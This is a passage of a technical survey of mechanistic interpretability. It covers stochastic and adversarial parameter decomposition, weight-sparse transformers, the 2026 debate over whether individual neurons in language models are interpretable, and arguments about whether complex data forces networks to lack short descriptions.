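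Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these long parts with rank-one matrices, each confined to a single weight matrix. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. A small learned function gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input, and training multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be anywhere from fully present to fully absent. Training also penalises high values of g, so a part should get a high value only if the output suffers without it. The method worked on the same toy networks and on two harder ones. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then applied a version of it to GPT-2 Small and found parts for concepts such as golf and basketball, but did not decompose the whole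 model.

### Ruling out a disguised lookup table

Parts can reproduce a network's outputs without reflecting how the network computes them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a part that produces the right output and declare it the only part needed for that text. They could then add one more part, never needed, to make all the parts add up to the original weights. The result would be a lookup table of the training data, built without looking inside the network.

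Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is therefore stricter and requires that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. The invented parts don't meet this requirement, because leaving a few of them switched on would spoil the output for other texts. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a second optimiser searches for the most damaging ones, and training adjusts the parts to reduce the damage.

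VPD also penalizes one part used half the time slightly more than two parts each used a quarter of the time, which encourages it to put unrelated jobs in separate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this partly by the number of bits each part needs. Rounding a part's numbers causes an error on every input that uses the part, so frequently used parts need more precision. If the error grows with the square of the amount of rounding, a part used four times as often needs one more bit per number.

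### Ten thousand parts for a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They excluded the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, which left 28 million weights. The method could use up to 38,912 parts and used 9,972. Processing a token required an average of 205 parts, or about 2% of those used.

These parts shorten the description of what the network does on a single token, but not the full list of weights. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the shape of its matrix. The 205 parts used for a single token take 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the weights, while all 9,972 parts take between 15 and 38 million.

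A separate network is also needed to predict which parts each token uses. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. This network is a research tool, and the parts add up to the model without it, but a reader who wants the short description of a new text has to run it or find a substitute. Automatically generated labels describe when each part matters, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that some labels miss what the part does.

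The number of parts is more encouraging because it suggests that the network has a limited set of mechanisms. When the researchers varied the available room from half to four times the original amount, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, by a slightly different count, with about the same accuracy. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to the available room.

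How faithful the description is depends on how many parts stay switched on.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of the original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The short description, with 205 parts per token, therefore performs like the same model after 12% of its training. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 did about as well by this measure, though it replaced the activations at only one point. Because GPT-4 is a much larger model, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

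The stricter demand is only partly met. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were useless. Perfect resistance to such a search may be the wrong goal, because every unused mechanism in a network with superposition adds a little noise. A search that removes only the noise pushing in one direction can make the rest add up. Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure how much resistance is enough.

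VPD makes progress on attention, which circuit tracing had mostly treated as fixed. An attention head determines how much a token attends to an earlier one by comparing the token's query with the earlier token's key. In the second layer, several heads attend to recent tokens, and one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix account for much of this behaviour across the heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other parts hardly changed it. Explaining each head separately would have meant describing the same mechanism several times.

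### Six parts or 150

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that still predicted this word. Six parts were enough when everything else was simply switched off, and the resulting explanation was very easy to read. Four of them carry to the next position the information that "princess" is female. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The six parts also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

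But even with those six parts intact, a damaging choice among the others pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005. When the researchers required the set to withstand such choices, it grew to 150 parts, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. The six parts can produce the word, but they don't include whatever normally suppresses competing words. They also gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the model's own, which is another sign that they leave out computation the model performs.

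This casts doubt on many short circuits that researchers have found by switching off as much of a network as possible, since those circuits may be short because the test was easy. But the longer set depends on how hard an opponent tries to break the explanation, and the researchers did not try to understand all 150 parts.

The set for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 parts and included 95 of the 150 from the first sentence, at the same positions, so some of the work of explaining one sentence carries over to the other. Even a full account of which parts influence which would not let a reader calculate the output, because the parts interact inside neurons, whose responses are not simple sums. Nobody has described those interactions in full. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

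### Larger models, one subject at a time

In a post announcing VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called parameter decomposition more or less ready for use at scale on models that people care about. However, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the four-layer model was still the largest with a full decomposition as of July 2026.

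Their own method scales to larger models by explaining only part of each one. The user picks some texts, and the method splits up only the weights that matter for them, leaving the rest as one unexplained remainder. For the four-layer model and text in CSS, a language for styling web pages, it found 1,638 parts using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. That is a sixth as many parts as for the whole model, even though CSS is a narrow subject. A model made of these parts alone still predicted CSS roughly as the original did, but failed on other languages.

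Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting its token tables. They chose two very common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 parts. When they swapped the outputs of two pairs of these parts, the model exchanged the two endings, with almost no change on most other text. Training had not rewarded this, so the swap is good evidence that the parts are real. But the researchers call such short memorised phrases an easy target, and a network may have backup mechanisms that are hidden in the remainder.

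They report that two runs on these phrases in the four-layer model agreed strongly. Two full decompositions of that model agreed less. Their best-matching parts had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. The number of parts may therefore be more stable than the parts themselves.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in larger models VPD's parts can't be interpreted and are poor for editing. The paper proposes a rival method, but no published full decomposition of a larger model contradicts its claim. A deeper model also gives the search for damaging combinations more to exploit, and the researchers expect the search to need more steps.

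### Training a network with few connections

Individual weights are hard to read partly because superposition creates connections between unrelated concepts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing them might leave a sparse network that shows only the intended circuits.

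OpenAI had already tried building such networks directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that ordinary models are sparse only in that few neuron activations matter at any one moment.

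To measure how easy these networks are to describe, the team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, an algorithm removed as many neurons and channels (single positions in a list of activations) as it could while keeping the loss on the task below a target. Removing a neuron or channel meant fixing it at its average activation. Those that remained form the circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect them. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general code. Removing the circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely harmed performance on the task.

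The factor of 16 may overstate the difference, because the count uses individual neurons and channels as its units. An ordinary network could have a compact mechanism spread across many neurons or channels, like the attention parts that VPD found, and still score poorly.

In a network of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. If the wider network has ten times as many weights, so that one in 10,000 is nonzero instead of one in 1,000, its description is only about 12% longer. Recording each nonzero weight's position takes about 14.7 bits instead of 11.4, and its value takes 16 bits in either case. However, Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

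### How a sparse network closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, the team's word for neurons and channels, and 9 connections. It works in two steps.

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any token that opens a string. A second neuron is positive if the opening mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position. The sign of the copied number decides which mark the model predicts.

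Suppose a string begins with a double quotation mark and runs for eight more tokens. In simplified numbers, the first signal is 1 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else, so the head attends to that mark. The head copies the second signal from there, which is +1, so the model closes the string with a double quotation mark. If the string had begun with a single quotation mark, the copied value would have been −1. The distance between the opening and closing marks hardly matters.

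This account fully describes the circuit, but not everything its components do. The components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which are used for the task, and some components also respond to other things in ordinary code.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 would separate them. But two in twenty tokens also give 0.1. If this explanation is right, the model should close long nested lists wrongly, and it does. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can also make it close a flat list with two brackets.

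An explanation that predicts unexpected mistakes is much better supported than one that only fits the examples it was based on. But the explanation here is less compact than it looks. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out 59 smaller components with another 1,217 connections. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

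*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of chosen circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not the case in ordinary models, including Pythia-70m.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A small circuit in a sparse network shows that the task has a short solution, but an ordinary network may solve the task differently, just as the Clock and Pizza networks computed the same sums in different ways. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to narrow this gap but not close it, so they don't propose replacing frontier models with sparse ones.

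The trick with long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that both kinds of network track nesting in a similar way. This evidence is indirect, since other methods of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

The team then trained a sparse model to accompany an existing ordinary model with four layers. They also trained bridges, simple functions that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded good predictions even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal to the value for a single mark. When they translated this change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model's probability of predicting a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on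 whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These tests show that the ordinary model stores the type of quotation mark in a form that a bridge can reach, and that the model uses this information. They do not show that it finds and copies the information through the same few connections. To show that, the intermediate steps would have to match too. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

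They suggest training sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for patterns that recur in larger ordinary models. They also suggest bridging a frontier model only on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception. Even if the method scales well, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

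## The 2026 audits of single neurons

Researchers built transcoders, parameter decompositions and weight-sparse models partly because the neurons of ordinary networks seemed too tangled to interpret one at a time. Two studies from 2023 supported that view. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a study at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the study's most lenient measure.

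Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI study and now works at the AI company Goodfire. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had drawn the wrong lesson from results like these. Other researchers published measurements within weeks, some supporting his argument and some not.

### Rereading the car and the dogs

The case against neurons began with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that the first project in mechanistic interpretability tried to reverse engineer this network and got stuck on neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In*, one of the project's papers, describes circuits that make sense, such as one that detects cars from their wheels and windows. It also describes one that did not seem to make sense, in which a car detector feeds a set of neurons in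 the next layer that mostly detect dogs.

Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. That would require some later neuron to combine the dog neurons in a way that isolates the car signal. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example with the right structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he also now thinks that the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape they share.

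The retrained networks matter more than the loss of the superposition hypothesis's best-known example, which weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. He blames the original result on design faults that made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

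He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. One neuron in a small version may cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular cars. He didn't see small networks combining unrelated concepts in one neuron, which the superposition hypothesis would predict. But the result also implies that the list of concepts gets longer as the network grows, even if each concept is readable.

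AlexNet provides evidence to the contrary, since its neurons explain it less well than the main directions of its activations do. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so it may have similar design faults.

### One job with offshoots

Language models have neurons that look just as mixed. Cammarata attributes most of this to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new triggers from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but someone who has followed its training can see how one led to the other.

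This account is plausible, but a chain of associations can connect almost any two things after the fact. Snapshots from training can test it, because the offshoots should appear in the order it predicts. Cammarata says that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. Even so, a reader can't work out "do it yourself" from "iy" without being told, so each offshoot makes the neuron's description longer.

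His estimates count neuron poles instead of neurons. Many current language models use a gated neuron, which takes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them after passing one through a smooth cutoff:

activation = SiLU(gate sum) × second sum, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the gate sum is 4 and the second sum is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If the second sum is −3 instead, the activation is about −11.8. If the gate sum is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size, whether the second sum is 3 or −3. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign. It adds its output list to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles can have different functions.

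In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata warns against relying on these percentages, because they depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Their tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. In small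 samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

The 1.7% and 90% figures also measure different things, so the rise between them is not progress on one scale. The OpenAI study scored how well descriptions predicted activations in an old model, while the new figure is a judgement about how many functions a pole has in a recent model.

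### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested neurons more formally. Tigges and colleagues named three results that would have counted against neurons as units of explanation. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, so that only groups of them meant anything. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly might be too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

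Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts, while one shared expert processes every token. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers kept the 320 most strongly active on each token, switched off the other 92.2%, and left the shared expert unchanged. Switching off these neurons raised the loss by 2.9%.

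The 2.9% rise in loss is modest but not negligible. In the example used earlier to judge GPT-4's dictionary, the original loss was 2.6 bits and ten times as much compute lowered it by 0.2 bits, so a 2.9% rise would be like training the model with about 42% of its compute. The surviving neurons keep their real activations, so the experiment tests how many neurons matter at a time, not whether anyone can describe them.

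To find a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for an overwhelming share of the effect. The others had a few, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Because modes are defined by circuits, two topics that the network handles in the same way count as one mode, so counting by topic could give a higher number.

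AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described each one in ordinary language. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text.

The accuracy would mean less in ordinary use, because random text makes this test fairly easy and strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 10,000, and its description gives the wrong answer for 5% of passages, both those where the neuron fires strongly and those where it doesn't. Across all 10,000 passages, the description would produce about 500 false alarms for one real case.

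The simulation test is harder. The judge model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of text where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this reversed the increase in loss caused by ablating the neuron. The average was 73% of a ceiling on how much could be reversed. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 bits and the ceiling was 0.08 bits, a score of 73% would mean that the predictions reversed about 0.058 bits of the increase.

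In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the examples its author had seen would probably not lead to such text. But a description could pass this test by naming one strong trigger and still miss others.

These are better tests than asking whether a label looks sensible. Tigges and colleagues also report that descriptions work best for roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations, which account for most of its influence. But the 73% applies to one neuron at a time. When Anthropic replaced all the MLP outputs of a model with a transcoder's predictions, errors at each layer fed into the next, and the same could happen if descriptions replaced all the neurons at once.

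*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports less favourable results for interpreting single neurons. Across several kinds of language model, even the neurons that matter most for a given concept respond to other concepts too. But each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. A neuron might have an activation of about 2 for one concept and about 6 for another. This is compatible with the Goodfire results if the strongest range accounts for most of the neuron's effect, but a full description would need a label for each range.

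### What a neuron adds

A neuron's effects can look simple even when its triggers look confusing, so Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined the fixed list of numbers that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They read these lists with the J-lens, a tool that finds which words an activation makes more likely later on.

Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the underlying measurement. While a model reads text, the researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the last layer moves in response. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J, which represents the layer's typical influence on the output. For a neuron with output list w,

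effect on the scores of words ≈ U × J × w

where U is the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. Because J is an average, the result may be misleading for a neuron whose effect varies a lot with context.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although its inputs look like a mixture of religion and computer security. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Its activations are negative when it promotes the word, so its output list has to be read with the sign reversed.

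In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result is strong but narrow, because it covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion. A neuron that adds different things on different occasions could still pass the audit. The result also doesn't explain what makes a neuron fire. Predicting when the John neuron fires requires knowing about both the Gospel and the program, and perhaps many other Johns.

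Shone and Dunlap next moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This could make an explanation much shorter, because one vocabulary may work for nearly the whole model, and readers would not need a translation between each pair of layers.

The results on facts shorten the explanation less. A model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. These neurons were generally related to the fact, so people can understand what each one contributes, unlike in the lookup that Google DeepMind failed to decode in Pythia. But an explanation of how the model recalls one fact still has to list many neurons.

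Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the readings were good enough to use. They chose neurons whose descriptions suggested a link to harmful text and used them to detect it, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Adding neurons' output lists to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Largely mistaken readings would probably have failed both tests.

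### Circuits made of neurons

Most earlier tracing used learned features, on the assumption that too many neurons take part in any one computation. In November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory Transluce challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that circuits built from neurons could be as small and as faithful as those built from SAE features.

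On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. Small groups of neurons also carried out steps in going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, a task Anthropic had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One such step was finding the state, and changing the neurons changed the answer. Tracing these steps through neurons did not require a second network, as tracing with a transcoder does.

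Linsefors also finds support in the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which found fewer parts in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. Their four-layer model has 12,288 neurons, calculated from its dimensions, and the decomposition used fewer than 10,000 parts, including those for attention. If each neuron contained many separate mechanisms, one would expect more parts than neurons.

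### More neurons per token in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six are mixtures of experts, and the other 17 are dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

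The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
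| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

As models grow, the account of a single token gets shorter relative to the weights but takes a person longer to read. If each neuron had a ten-word label, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about nine hours to read the labels for one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 190 hours in the largest.

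These counts are compatible with Transluce's circuits of about 100 neurons because the requirements differ. A circuit for subject-verb agreement only has to preserve the choice between two forms of a word, while staying within the loss budget means preserving the model's probabilities for every possible next token, on all kinds of text. The budget is also stricter for larger models, because 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller amount. Much of the increase may consist of neurons that each improve the prediction very slightly, as we would expect on the long-tail view.

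inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire tested. Including the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, about 18% of the active neurons stay on under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all of them together brings this down to 12% for the same loss, still half as much again as the published 7.8%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly numbers, its neurons will respond mostly to numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens are sorted. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

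These results don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, because the study measured how many neurons a model needs, not what they mean. Its author planned a separate test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

### The choice of texts

All these figures are averages over some collection of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text largely determines how easy a network is to explain. People want explanations partly to anticipate behaviour not yet seen, so success on familiar text is the least informative. The essay proposes testing explanations on harder text, including invented patterns that the model has to pick up from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the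 model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

The objection applies most to the ablation result. Activations that are weak and unnecessary on ordinary text may be strong or important on a jailbreak. The choice of text can also hide rare modes. In a sample with few passages about storms, the Colorado neuron would appear to have only one mode. The tests in which a model wrote its own text for a neuron go somewhat beyond the collected examples, but they test for more of what the description already covers.

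### Readable parts and the length of the whole

Cammarata's essay had enthusiasts, one of whom called it the most important AI paper of the year, but other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

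Potts's complaint is weaker since November, because the later studies tested descriptions against what neurons do. Hilton's figure is harder to answer. Both it and the 90% figure can be true, although they sound incompatible, because a person can know what most neurons respond to and still be unable to say how the network computes its answers. Hilton's organisation had the same problem with its network of 432 weights, where knowing roughly what several neurons do did not explain the whole network.

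A rough calculation for Qwen3-32B shows the difference. The model's dimensions imply about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Labelling each pole in ten words would take 33 million words, about a year of full-time reading. As plain text, the labels would take up about 1.6 billion bits, compared with 525 billion for the weights at 16 bits each. If people could predict the model's behaviour from those labels, the labels would compress the model by a factor of about 300.

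The labels can't do that on their own, because they leave out the attention heads and describe what a neuron responds to without identifying which earlier neurons make it respond. This model has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, and nobody has shown that a short list of them is enough for text in general. Circuits such as Transluce's supply the connections for one task at a time.

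The audits therefore support the claim that most neurons are readable, at least when strongly active on ordinary text. They provide little evidence that the whole network has a short explanation, and the counts from Gemma 3 are evidence against it. Cammarata doesn't claim to have a full solution, and he leaves open how important combinations of neurons are.

His retrained image networks suggest a way the list might be shortened. If a large network's neurons for particular cars are refinements of a small network's single car neuron, the labels form a tree, and a reader could stop at whatever level of detail a question requires. The upper levels would predict more of the network's behaviour if the branches divided regularly, but "do it yourself" growing out of "iy" suggests that they may not always do so.

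## Tic-tac-toe, Go and natural text: does complicated data force a complicated network?

Researchers' lists of the neurons and features in large language models run to millions of entries. Better methods might shorten these lists, unless they are long because the text that the models learned to predict is complicated. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that because the world is complicated, a capable network has no short description. The essay is mainly about brains, but its argument starts from artificial networks.

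### From three rules to balloons

A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least so far, people need a compact description to meaningfully understand such a system.

Good play in tic-tac-toe has a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable description for Go. Writers have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, but any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve a player's results. Lillicrap and Kording call rules with this property heavy-tailed.

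They think the everyday world is at least as complicated. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, so a network that matches their knowledge has to store a huge number of such facts. The training code can stay short because the network learns them from the data.

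The step about balloons is the counting argument for stored facts, and it holds for any facts that are truly arbitrary. It is much less clear how many facts are. Lillicrap and Kording say that people possibly know megabytes about each kind of object, and certainly more than a few bytes. For 30,000 kinds, the total could be anywhere from about 100 kilobytes, less than a short novel, to 30 gigabytes or more. Even if a network has to store 30 gigabytes of facts, the computation that uses them could still be simple.

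### Why Go needs so many rules

Lillicrap and Kording support the step about Go by counting games. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, so specifying one takes about 5,300 bits. A fact that rules out half of the games reduces this by one bit.

But the number of possible games is a poor guide to the length of the rules for playing well. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large heaps the number of possible games is enormous, yet the winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and always leave an even number of 1s in each column. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, so a player who leaves them can force a win.

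Go also has a short recipe for perfect play, which is to follow every possible continuation to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed outcome. A program for this takes a few lines and works for tic-tac-toe as well, but no computer could finish running it for Go. Go seems to lack a short recipe that is also fast enough to use, and a network with a fixed amount of computation per move may need many special rules in place of the search it can't carry out.

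*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games. It started from the rules of the game and a short learning algorithm, without any human games, so the megabytes of information that ended up in its weights can't have come from the peculiarities of the world.

### Measuring what a network can learn from data

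Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of the structure in data that takes limits on computation into account. It is the two-part code with a time limit. Among all programs P that run within a time T, they look for the one that minimises

length of P + expected bits needed to encode the data using P

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity. The second term, computed for that same program, measures what remains unpredictable. Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than guessing. A repeating pattern also has little, because a very short program can predict it.

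They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | What happened in training |
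|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | The model soon predicted it well, and learned little structure |
| 30 | Looks random | The model made no progress |
| 54 | Partly ordered | The model kept improving, and learned a lot of structure |

All three rules are equally short, so a simple source can produce data from which a network learns a great deal. But a network given more computation can learn less from such data. In a second experiment with rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly, while another could work through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct model did better. It probably learned more and more patterns, such as shapes that move along the row, and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model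 had found the simple rule.

So a network can be complicated because its data is complicated, or because it has too little time to compute the answer in a simple way. The second cause explains Go better. Finzi and colleagues expect the drop to be rare, however. They think more computation usually reveals more structure in natural data.

Their measurements also distinguish the total information in data from the structure a network can learn. A collection of small photographs contained the most information but the least learnable structure. Over 99% of its information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values, which a network doesn't need to store. Web text had the most structure, followed by records of chess games, but structure was a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Text is therefore a hard case for short descriptions, but much less hard than its raw size suggests.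 These estimates come from training particular networks, and a better learner might need a shorter program.

Stephen Wolfram, who made these automata famous, is more pessimistic than Lillicrap and Kording. He claims that training exploits computations that happen to give the right results, and that there need not be a shorter account of why they work. Rule 30 is an example, since nobody knows a general way to predict its later rows that is much quicker than running it. But the rule takes only eight bits to write down, so a computation with no known shortcut can still have a short description. The model's failure on rule 30 also suggests that training doesn't easily capture this kind of computation. And although training didn't dictate how the networks should add modulo 113, they learned a method that people can explain with school trigonometry. Wolfram could still be right about parts of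 larger networks.

### A power law of skills

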